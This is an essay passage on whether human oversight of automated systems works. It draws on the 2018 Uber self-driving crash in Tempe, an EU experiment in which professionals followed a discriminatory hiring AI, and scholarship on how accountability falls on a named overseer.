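*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest a machine can be wrongly blamed for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where operators had to deal with misleading instruments.

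The best-known test of the idea came in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
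| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification changes repeatedly, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identifies an imminent collision and starts a one-second delay before responding |
| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and relied on the operator to step in.

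As a warning, the alert was useless. It came 0.2 seconds before impact, and drivers in the pooled takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. (Her lawyers disputed that she was watching the show.)

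The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the recordings it had of operators' behavior. Other factors included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

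A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was the only person convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had real control and neglected a duty she could have carried out, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But psychologists had known for decades that people stop paying attention to dependable automation. Uber still had one person monitor the car for hours, removed the colleague who might have noticed a lapse in attention, and seldom checked on the person left. Only Vasquez got a criminal record, but her guilt doesn't make Uber's choices less important.

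A fully attentive overseer may have even less control than Vasquez did. The recruiter, for example, can't check 3,700 rejections in a morning.

### Does required oversight work?

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested oversight in a setting much like the recruiter's. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Some made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair.

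The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased with the fair system but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

Discrimination is hard to spot in individual cases because the pattern appears only across many decisions. If a system rejects one qualified woman, she may have had a stronger rival. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, one of the harms the AI Act is meant to address, though it is weak evidence about obvious faults, such as an agent rejecting everyone. Someone who compares rejection rates every week would have a better chance of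 catching discrimination.

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. The policies may also do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame the frontline worker when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan.

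Green's argument is strongest where human review is the main safeguard. It applies less strongly to the AI Act, because Article 14 adds to requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management. Still, an employer could easily point to its named recruiter as proof that the agent is under control. His remedy would be simple to apply here. Before using the agent, the employer could plant 50 wrongful rejections among real ones and count how many the recruiter finds under a normal workload.

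### What a named overseer can still do

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people fill several roles in automated decisions. They may correct mistakes, explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, or be answerable for what happened. A person who is bad at one of these tasks may be good at another.

A rejected applicant might write to say that the agent misread a foreign degree. The recruiter could never have checked all 3,700 applications, but can check this one. The applicant has shown the recruiter where to look and supplied the missing knowledge, which solves much of the problem of rare errors. When software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, EU data-protection law already gives that person, in many cases, the right to contest it and to have a human intervene.

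This is a good reason to keep a named overseer even if the overseer catches few errors in advance. But a named overseer helps only if people know that something went wrong and the decision can still be changed. An applicant can't see that the agent rejects women more often than men, and no appeal could have helped Elaine Herzberg. Where harm is immediate and permanent, the law needs to require limits on the machine itself.

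Naming someone also doesn't create accountability if that person had no say in how the system works. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people they have given the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and that they allow independent review after an incident. The employer could make the recruiter responsible for handling complaints and a senior manager responsible for the agent's permissions and the recruiter's workload. If the recruiter missed a wrongful rejection among the 3,700, investigators would also have to ask the manager why one person had so many to check.
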